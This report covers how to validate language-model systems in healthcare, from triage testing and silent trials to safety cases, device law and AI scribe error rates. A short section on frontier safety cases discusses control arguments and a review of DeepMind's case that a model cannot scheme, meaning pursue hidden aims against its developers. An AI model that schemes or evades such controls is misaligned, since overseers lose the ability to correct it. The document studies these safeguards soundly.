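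The basic test is unsafe when one answer is rare. Suppose three nurses agree completely on 100 messages, two of which are urgent. A program that always answers "routine" does as well as any nurse on 98 messages, so ρ_model is 0.98 and ρ_*j* is 1. With an allowance of 0.2, the program passes easily despite missing both urgent messages. The clinics would need the modified version that Calderon and colleagues provide for unbalanced labels.

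Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe a newer test that doesn't require the same people to label every case. It repeatedly draws random samples of cases and a panel of human labels for each, then replaces one label per case with the model's. *R*_human is the agreement within the all-human panels, corrected for chance, and *R*_mixed is the agreement after the replacement. For panels of the standard size, the model passes if this holds in at least 95% of the samples:

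*R*_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − *R*_human) > *R*_human

If human agreement is 0.80, the mixed panels' agreement must stay above 0.78. The correction for chance makes this test much harder for a poor model to pass. In the example with three nurses, the program that always answers "routine" would lower agreement from 1 to about 0.49, so it would fail.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 cases were often enough, but 100 of the clinics' messages would include only about two urgent ones. Either test could show that a model is an acceptable substitute for a typical nurse on typical messages, yet show almost nothing about how it handles emergencies.

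There is also good evidence for model graders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 models label 100 texts from each, then labeled the same texts themselves. The recent models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans, and clearer instructions improved agreement among all coders, human and model. So when a grader and a nurse disagree, the cause may be the definition of "urgent". The clinics could have several models label a batch of messages, have nurses discuss the ones the models disagree on, and rewrite the definition before labeling the test set.

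A grader with high agreement can still be unsafe to use, because its errors may all be in the same direction. Yang and Wang simulated a safety study of an antibiotic in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeler with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two labelers with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on whether the patient had received the drug, led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

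Using a model as a grader is soundest when people have tested it on the same task, when those people agree reasonably well among themselves, and when its errors are unlikely to coincide with those of the system it grades. A copy of the graded model fails the last condition because it will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. The clinics could use a grader to compare early prompts or look for false alarms, but they need people to make the final count of missed urgent messages. No tool or combination of tools in the Medicaid study was accurate enough to triage messages without a physician, so none could be trusted to decide which urgent messages another system had missed.

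### Running the system silently

Once a system has passed its test on stored messages, the clinics can run it in a silent trial, alongside their existing practice and without showing anyone its output. Staff keep reading every message, and the clinics compare the system's labels with the decisions of staff and, later, independent reviewers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended setting that doesn't affect patient care. At 300 messages a day, the clinics would need about 50 days to collect 15,000.

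A silent trial can reveal problems that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In development, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above a randomly chosen infant without one, was 0.90. In the silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

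*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in how hospitals adopt AI. Silent trials could provide some of this evidence, but hospitals run them in very different ways. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that terms and reporting are inconsistent and that there is no formal guidance. An international project, CANAIRI, is now developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

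A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the system's output, because nobody sees it. Nurses may come to trust the "routine" label and read those messages less carefully, or ignore alerts after too many false ones. To find out, the clinics would have to introduce the system gradually, perhaps at one site, with a second nurse checking a sample of messages. Before the silent trial, they should also decide what to do if the system flags an emergency that staff have missed, since leaving the patient waiting to protect the experiment would be indefensible.

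### Failures too rare to test for

A limit of 1% is practical to test, but some failures have to be much rarer. Suppose the clinics' system also sends automatic replies, and they want 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million contains dangerous advice. By the same reasoning, they would need to check about 3 million replies and find no dangerous ones, which would take 27 years at 300 replies a day.

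Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also begin with the binomial distribution. If a program fails on each input with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

If a system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it must run for at least about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the frequent faults appear first and each remaining one takes longer to find.

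Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system work for *t*₀ hours should give it this probability of working for another *t* hours:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. Likewise, after 299 urgent messages without a miss, the chance of no miss in the next 299 would be about even. People can justify more confidence only if they already had good reason for it, such as the success of similar systems. But that kind of evidence is usually modest too. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 92% after 11 successes.

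Language models face this problem too. A computer can run millions of test messages in a short time, and Butler and Finelli allow that very fast testing can help with systems that receive inputs slowly, but somebody still has to determine whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that even when computing is cheap, the trustworthiness of whatever judges the answers becomes the main source of doubt as tests get longer. A grader that misses one dangerous reply in ten can't establish a failure rate of one in a million, however many replies it reads, unless the clinics know how often it misses them. The test messages would also have to resemble real ones, including the strange ones that patients rarely send.

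Littlewood and Strigini say that how much testing can show depends on the system, the budget and what people already know about similar systems, so their work doesn't set a universal numerical limit. When a requirement is stricter than testing can support, they see three honest options: use the system while admitting limited confidence in it, openly relax the requirement, or don't use the system. The clinics also have an easier remedy that aircraft designers often lack. They can have a nurse approve each reply before it goes out, so a dangerous reply reaches a patient only if the nurse misses it too.

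## Assurance cases for systems built on a general model

Suppose the clinics' system has missed no urgent messages in its test and has done well in its silent trial. The clinics still have to explain why those results, the nurses' checks and what they know about the developer together justify using it. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it for weak points. Engineers call it a safety case when it argues that a system is safe.

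### Origin in the nuclear industry

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, according to Habli and colleagues. They were part of a change in how the country regulated dangerous industries. Regulators set goals and left each operator to argue, with evidence, that it had met them, rather than prescribing every precaution. Operators knew their plants best, and detailed rules tended to fall behind the technology.

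Other industries followed after disasters of their own. Offshore oil and gas producers adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and the Clapham rail crash in 1988. High-rise housing was the most recent to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

The approach suits general models in one way, since nobody could write detailed rules for every task people might give them. But it relies on operators knowing their own systems, and a company that rents a language model over the internet knows far less about it than a nuclear operator knows about its reactor.

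### The parts of a case

Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each kind of statement its own shape.

| Element | Shape | Example from the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, or "goal" | Rectangle | The system marks fewer than 1% of urgent messages as routine |
| Context | Rounded box | Messages in English from adult patients, in weekday office hours |
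| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each way an urgent message could be left waiting |
| Evidence, or "solution" | Circle | Results of the test on stored messages |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The developer does not change the model that the clinics tested |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The clinics' reason for setting the limit at 1% |

The author of an assurance case starts with one top claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. An assumption is a statement the author accepts as true without offering evidence, and writing it down lets readers dispute it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that a hollow diamond under a claim means the author still has to develop the argument for it.

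A vague top claim, such as "Our AI assistant is safe", makes everything below it hard to judge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify, among other things, the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and how much risk is acceptable.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues designed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to show how the parts of a safety case for an AI system fit together. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* explains that it joins three earlier methods from the university, which cover ethics, whole autonomous systems and machine learning. The argument's modules form a hierarchy, with ethics at the top, then the whole system, then the model.

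The ethics module's main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. In the clinics, nurses would save time while patients faced the risk of a missed message. The clinics would therefore need evidence that patients also benefit, perhaps through faster calls about urgent messages, and that no group of patients faces the risk without benefiting. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements.

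The system module covers hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. One example is a satellite system that detects wildfires. It could miss a real fire or send firefighters to one that doesn't exist. The engineers therefore required it to identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captured and to raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. The clinics' limits on missed messages and false alarms work the same way.

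Evidence for this module includes a description of how people actually work. In intensive care, for example, written procedures require nurses to wait for a prescription before giving a drug by infusion, but in an emergency they may have to start without one. A system that required the prescription could delay treatment. The clinics would also need to watch what staff do with messages, not just read the office manual.

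The two modules at the bottom cover purpose-specific models and general-purpose models. The purpose-specific module needs evidence about the training and test data, and about whether the model meets targets that engineers derived from the hazards. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. It proposed a dangerously large change in dose in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3%. When the researchers changed the training to penalize large jumps, the model's rate fell to 8%.

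The general-purpose module covers a model's capabilities and the safeguards around them. Its evidence comes from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. For example, UK and US government institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tested how well its safeguards worked.

A general model can support the system module directly, or support a purpose-specific module if someone has adapted it to one job. Habli and colleagues place retrieval, where software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, in the purpose-specific module. If the clinics' system looked up their triage protocol, they would have to show that it finds the right page, that the page is current and that the model follows it. Fine-tuning on patients' messages belongs in the same module,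 because the clinics choose the data for that one task. The prompt belongs there too. Although the clinics didn't train the model, most of their argument about it is therefore in the purpose-specific module.

### AMLAS and the missing training data

York uses AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the purpose-specific module. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages, each producing part of the safety case.

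| Stage | What the team does | Can the clinics do it with a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the model must meet, given the rest of the system | Yes |
| Requirements | Turn them into measurable targets, including for difficult inputs | Yes |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the data for training and testing | Only the test data and any fine-tuning data |
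| Learning | Choose and train a model, and record the reasons for each decision | Only the choice of a finished model, its prompt and any fine-tuning |
| Verification | Test the model on hard cases that its developers haven't seen | Yes, using private messages |
| Deployment | Test the model inside the real system and monitor it | Yes, while the tested version stays available |

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example in which a car has to recognize stop signs. The model must detect a sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 meters. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that don't appear on UK roads. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team also adds artificial ones.

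The clinics can't make corrections like these to a general model's original training data. AMLAS requires a team to argue that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data. A hospital that knew this could test the model on more women. If the developer doesn't disclose its data, the clinics won't know which patients to worry about.

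AMLAS allows a team to begin with someone else's model. In the stop-sign example, the team starts with a model used in an autonomous truck and records why driving a truck is similar enough to driving a car. But the clinics would struggle to write such an explanation for a model trained on undisclosed text. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily for traditional machine learning, not for large language models. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that general-purpose systems can be developed in such complex ways that established methods no longer apply.

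Without the evidence from training, the clinics have to rely more on verification. AMLAS can still guide them. One of its examples is a model that sorted patients with retinal disease into four levels of urgency. It marked 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist made the same mistake 20 times on the same cases. The clinics can make such a comparison without knowing the training data, but they need enough urgent cases, which limits how much they can show by testing alone.

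### A case for the message sorter

In words instead of a diagram, the clinics' first draft might look like this:

- Claim 1: The message sorter is acceptably safe for these clinics.
  - Context: The clinics use a named model version, prompt and alert threshold to sort messages in English from adults in weekday office hours. "Acceptably safe" means that a nurse calls about at least 99% of urgent messages within 30 minutes, and that none waits past the end of the day.
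  - Strategy: Argue that the system rarely marks an urgent message routine, that nurses catch its mistakes, and that it hasn't changed since the test.
  - Claim 2: The system marks fewer than 1% of urgent messages as routine.
    - Evidence: It missed none of 299 urgent messages in the test.
  - Claim 3: Nurses find every urgent message that the system marked routine by the end of the day.
    - Evidence: The inbox log shows that a nurse opened every such message by 5 p.m.
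  - Claim 4: The system in use behaves like the one the clinics tested.
    - Evidence: The software requests the same model version.
    - Assumption: The developer does not change the model behind that version name.

This draft doesn't establish its top claim, though it looks reasonable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends attacking a case with "defeaters", which are specific doubts about any part of it. Before anyone relies on the case, the people who wrote it must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

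| Doubt | The clinics' best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients may now write differently from those in the test | The silent trial on current messages gave similar results | Refuted for now |
| Physicians may have labeled some urgent messages routine | Three physicians labeled each message and a senior one settled disagreements | Remaining risk |
| A nurse may not call in time about a message marked urgent | None in the draft | Survives |
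| A nurse may open a message without recognizing the danger | None, because the log shows only that she opened it | Survives |
| The end of the day may be too late for a patient having a stroke | Claim 2 makes such delays rare | Survives |
| The developer may change the model without notice | The contract forbids it, and the software company reruns a fixed set of messages every morning | Remaining risk |

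The doubt about calls reveals a gap in the logic. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Claims 2, 3 and 4 could all be true while a flagged message sat unanswered because nurses were busy with false alarms. The software might also return no label. The clinics need another claim about what happens after a message arrives in each pile, with response times as evidence.

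The inbox log illustrates another of their distinctions, between a measurement and the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The clinics measured whether nurses opened messages, but they need to know whether nurses recognize urgent ones. The clinics could test this by adding invented urgent messages to the routine ones and counting how many the nurses notice.

The answer matters even if the model meets its limit. At 300 messages each weekday, the clinics receive about 78,000 a year, of which 1,560 are urgent. A system that missed 1% of the urgent messages would put about 16 in the routine pile. If nurses overlooked 60% of those, as in the earlier example, about nine a year would go unnoticed all day, and Claim 3 would be false.

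The clinics can't fully refute the doubt about the developer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that third parties may update models outside the system owner's control. The morning check would catch a large change but could miss a small one that affected only rare messages.

### Designing the system so that less depends on the model

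When engineers can't show that a component is reliable, they can often change the system around it. Hawkins and colleagues say other components or human oversight may reduce what the model has to achieve, as long as the team considers people's tendency to trust automation too much.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler components that check a system's behavior while it runs. A nuclear plant's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and acts if one leaves its safe range, without needing a detailed picture of the reactor core. Guards work well when checking a result is easier than producing it. A hospital that couldn't retrain the sepsis model could have ordinary software hold back any recommendation that changed the dose too sharply.

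A guard for the message sorter is harder to write, because checking whether a message is urgent is much the same task as sorting it. Habli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with image classifiers. A monitor can switch to a simpler backup when performance drops, but the drop is hard to detect because nobody knows the correct answer at the time.

The clinics can still guard against some failures. They can restrict the system to two outputs, "urgent" and "routine", and have ordinary software send a message to the urgent pile if the model returns anything else or doesn't respond. A fixed rule can also send any message that mentions chest pain to the urgent pile. The rule would catch mostly obvious cases, but it would keep working if the developer changed the model.

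A second AI model could also check the first, though the two may make the same mistakes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) warns that models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, and that adapting one general model for both jobs may cause the two resulting models to fail in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby think different components working side by side probably make a system safer, but it is very hard to show by how much.

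Changing the nurses' routine would help more. If a nurse read every message marked routine within an hour, a miss by the model would usually delay a patient by an hour instead of a day. The model would mainly affect the order in which nurses read messages. The clinics could accept a higher miss rate, which would also take much less testing to demonstrate. However, they would save less of the nurses' time and would still need evidence that nurses read the routine messages carefully.

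Guards can create new hazards. If the software sent every message to the urgent pile whenever the model was unavailable, nurses might face 300 "urgent" messages in a day. The clinics would then need another fallback, such as going back to reading messages in order of arrival.

### Frontier developers' safety cases

Some AI developers also write safety cases for their most capable models, but these usually concern the general model itself, including whether it could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety. "Downstream" safety is the safety of a product in a particular setting. The same humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home and in a factory.

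A 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues, which McDermid and colleagues summarize, gives developers four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe.
- Control: safeguards would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the model safe.

McDermid and colleagues are particularly skeptical of deference, because the adviser may have the same weaknesses as the model it judges.

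The clinics would learn little about missed messages from even a convincing case of this kind. They would benefit more from a list of the ways the model tends to fail, which they could check against their own hazards. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers' tests could supply this information, but methods for passing it on still need research.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that researchers working on frontier safety cases have relied on the name and reputation of safety cases without using enough of their methods. These researchers justify their approach by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues say this justification fails if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

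Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize frontier safety cases for focusing on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A frontier developer may instead argue that a model is safe because tests didn't find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

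Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. A separate review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that the published case lacked basic context. It included no system model to show whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. It also covered "internal deployment" without fully specifying which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight.

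Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field is new and that its tests are often rigorous. Habli also helped develop the BIG argument, so the critics have their own approach to promote. Their point about testing is still strong, and it applies to deployers too. The clinics had no part in training their model, so their case also depends heavily on tests of a finished product. But the clinics have the advantage of knowing exactly where they will use it.

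### Criticisms of assurance cases

There is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues say that organizations adopt them because the idea seems sensible, not because studies have shown that it works. Aviation's good safety record doesn't settle the question. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its software met the safety requirements, but they credit slow and expensive checking, such as code reviews and testing, which may matter more than a good written case.

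The same record suggests that a case is most likely to go wrong in its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby trace crashes of modern aircraft to flawed requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger from a single faulty sensor. The clinics' draft had a similar weakness, with a sound test of the model but no claim that nurses would call in time.

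Writing a safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. Supporters reply that such cases fail because people write them to justify decisions they have already made. A team that starts with the hazards before choosing a design can still change the design when the argument fails. The clinics would gain most by drafting their case before signing a contract with the software company.

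Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their answer describes how people should use safety cases, but doesn't show that people usually use them that way.

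Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers in safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Defeaters and a separate "counter-case", which argues that the system is unsafe, are meant to correct for this. Experts disagree about a similar idea, the "risk case", which a second team would write for regulators to read alongside the safety case. McDermid and colleagues, including Habli, thought this might have considerable merit for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues, also including Habli, object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

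The clinics could use defeaters without settling that dispute. They could ask a nurse who will have to work with the system, and someone who represents patients, to write the list of doubts. The software company should answer them, but it shouldn't decide which answers are good enough, since it gets paid only if the clinics go ahead.

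## Validation in medicine

If a message sorter built on a general model counts as a medical device, the software company has to meet legal requirements for safety and performance before selling it. Otherwise, perhaps nobody outside the company and the clinics will examine the evidence that it is safe and performs well. Regulators decide whether a product is a medical device mainly by its purpose, whatever technology it uses.

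### Intended purpose in device law

Under UK device law, as under the EU AI Act, a product's intended purpose depends on what its supplier says about it on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material. Software is a medical device if this purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies these definitions to AI scribes, which record a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft a note for the clinician to check.

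Two of the MHRA's examples are scribes with the same function, which is to summarize a consultation for the clinician to review. Only one is a medical device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The other manufacturer presents its scribe as help with paperwork.

The same reasoning separates a general chatbot from a medical product built on the same model. The law firm Bristows notes in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that AI scribes commonly run on the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that sells a chatbot as an all-purpose assistant hasn't given it a medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their chest pain, but a software company that writes a prompt for the same model and sells the result for triaging patients has stated one.

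A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't stop a product from counting as a medical device if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. In another of the MHRA's examples, a company describes its scribe as purely administrative but offers an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses and treatments, with a warning that these don't replace traditional methods. The MHRA counts this scribe as a medical device. It also considers warnings the weakest way to reduce risk and wants manufacturers to try changing the design first.

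Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses several of the same examples but puts more weight on what a product does. It considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and marketing, and treats any scribe that makes clinical recommendations as a device.

| Function | Not a device | A device |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting referral letters | Passes on what the practitioner has said or written | Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments |
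| Medical coding | Assigns codes for conditions already documented | Draws diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
| Looking up reference information | Displays it without applying it to a patient | Applies it to a patient to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Reviewing a patient's history | Presents or organizes the complete record | Selects or ranks information to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |

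The TGA also lists prioritizing and triaging patients among the functions likely to make a scribe a device. By that standard, the clinics' message sorter would probably be a device too, even if the company called it inbox management.

The two regulators may disagree about unplanned outputs. The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs, such as a diagnosis the model made up, don't in themselves create a new intended purpose, although manufacturers should design their products to behave consistently with the stated one. The TGA was stricter in a 2025 report quoted in the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*. Developers told the TGA that their scribes only summarized, but users reported that the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician hadn't mentioned. The TGA concluded that this made them medical devices. A general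 model can do many things its integrator never advertised, so whether a product built on one counts as a medical device may depend on which view the regulator takes.

Whether a product is legally a medical device is weak evidence of whether it is fit for its purpose. In the MHRA's example, the two identical scribes would make the same mistakes, and they differ only in their advertising. Device status does determine who has to produce evidence and whether anyone can demand to see it.

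### Decision-support software in the United States

Congress exempted some medical software from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that helps professionals make decisions isn't a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
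3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current interpretation of the statute covering this software. It replaced a 2022 version, which critics said had added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA had been wary of software that gives a professional only one recommendation. It will now ease enforcement for some products that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

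The message sorter may well not qualify for the exemption. It analyzes text, so the ban on analyzing images doesn't rule it out. But front-desk staff, who aren't health professionals, also use its labels. A "routine" label alone gives a nurse no reasoning to review, and the sorter is meant to let nurses leave those messages until later. The JD Supra law bulletin *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

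The company could have the model give a reason for each label, such as "new chest pain, started an hour ago". The reason may not reflect how the model arrived at the label, but a nurse could still compare it with the message. Whether this would satisfy the fourth condition is debatable. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. They also call it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without inviting public comment.

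Australia has a similar exemption, but exempt software there is still a regulated device, whereas US software that meets the four conditions is not legally a device. The Australian supplier must notify the TGA, display how the software generated each recommendation and be able to show that the product meets the basic principles of safety and performance.

The FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after revising its guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The document divided the evidence into three questions: whether the software's output is soundly linked to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its input correctly, and whether the output achieves its purpose for the intended patients in actual care. The withdrawal repealed no legal requirements, and the questions are still useful, though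 the third is by far the hardest for the clinics to answer.

### Regulators' reviews of AI scribes

AI scribes are the best current test of rules based on intended purpose, because many doctors already use them. About 40% of UK general practitioners say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) spent a year reviewing AI medical scribes. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 responses to a voluntary survey, and then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and two needed more information. Many had begun as tools for transcription and paperwork, and the TGA said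 some suppliers might not have considered whether device rules applied to them.

In a short blog post, *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who works on health AI, says that none of the suppliers had registered their software as a device. This goes further than the findings that Information Age quotes, but at least some suppliers had clearly failed to seek approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes TGA official Tracey Duffy as saying the regulator was moving to enforcement against organizations that had deployed scribes as medical devices without approval.

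The review covered the 12 most popular products, so it doesn't show what share of all scribes are devices. The eight had gained functions for which the law requires evidence, apparently without going through the process that would have produced it, but the TGA didn't find that they worked badly. Software updates make it easy to add such functions to a product that uses a general model, since an integrator can add a diagnostic feature by changing a prompt.

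In the UK, the MHRA's guidance relaxed what the National Health Service (NHS) had required of suppliers. To join a register of self-certified scribes approved by the NHS, a supplier had needed to register its product as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which requires no outside certification. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a November 2025 search that found 118 scribes marketed for healthcare. Only nine openly claimed to be Class I devices, and the researchers could definitively find six of those on the MHRA's register.

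The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar tools may now face different rules because of how companies market them. It also argues that a summary is never purely administrative, because the model has to select which symptoms are important enough to include, and a doctor may later base a diagnosis on that selection. The RCP expects responsibility for mistakes to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

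The MHRA answers that software isn't diagnostic just because it produces a document that is useful in clinical decisions. Otherwise, software that reproduced a medical textbook would be a device. The comparison works for transcripts but less well for summaries, which leave things out. In all the MHRA's examples of scribes that aren't devices, a clinician reviews the output. Safety therefore depends on how often scribes make errors and how often clinicians catch them.

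### How often scribes make mistakes

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts from members of the public, some of whom had found mistakes that professionals had missed. One was a healthcare professional who noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary of their own care. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another case from Healthwatch England, in which the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination" and the patient was told they had the kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

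These accounts show what can happen but not how often, because people chose to send them. Healthwatch England also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults. It found that 38% supported introducing scribes and 37% opposed it, while 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's accuracy. Most patients may have no reason to check it themselves, since nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them.

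In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients and 45 were US outpatient encounters. The researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

They found the errors in three stages:

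1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived.

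At least one of these errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the rates aren't directly comparable because A received written transcripts while B and C received audio. None of the scribes had access to patient records, which could have prevented some errors. When Fox and colleagues left out invented identities and dates, the overall rate fell to 24.8%.

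Many of the remaining errors could affect treatment. One note recorded half the prescribed maximum dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribes B and C also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

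Clinicians checked small samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. Of the accepted candidates, a physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 as real errors, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, which makes their agreement with the models less reassuring. Either the models' standard was very strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags, and it is impossible to tell which from these samples.

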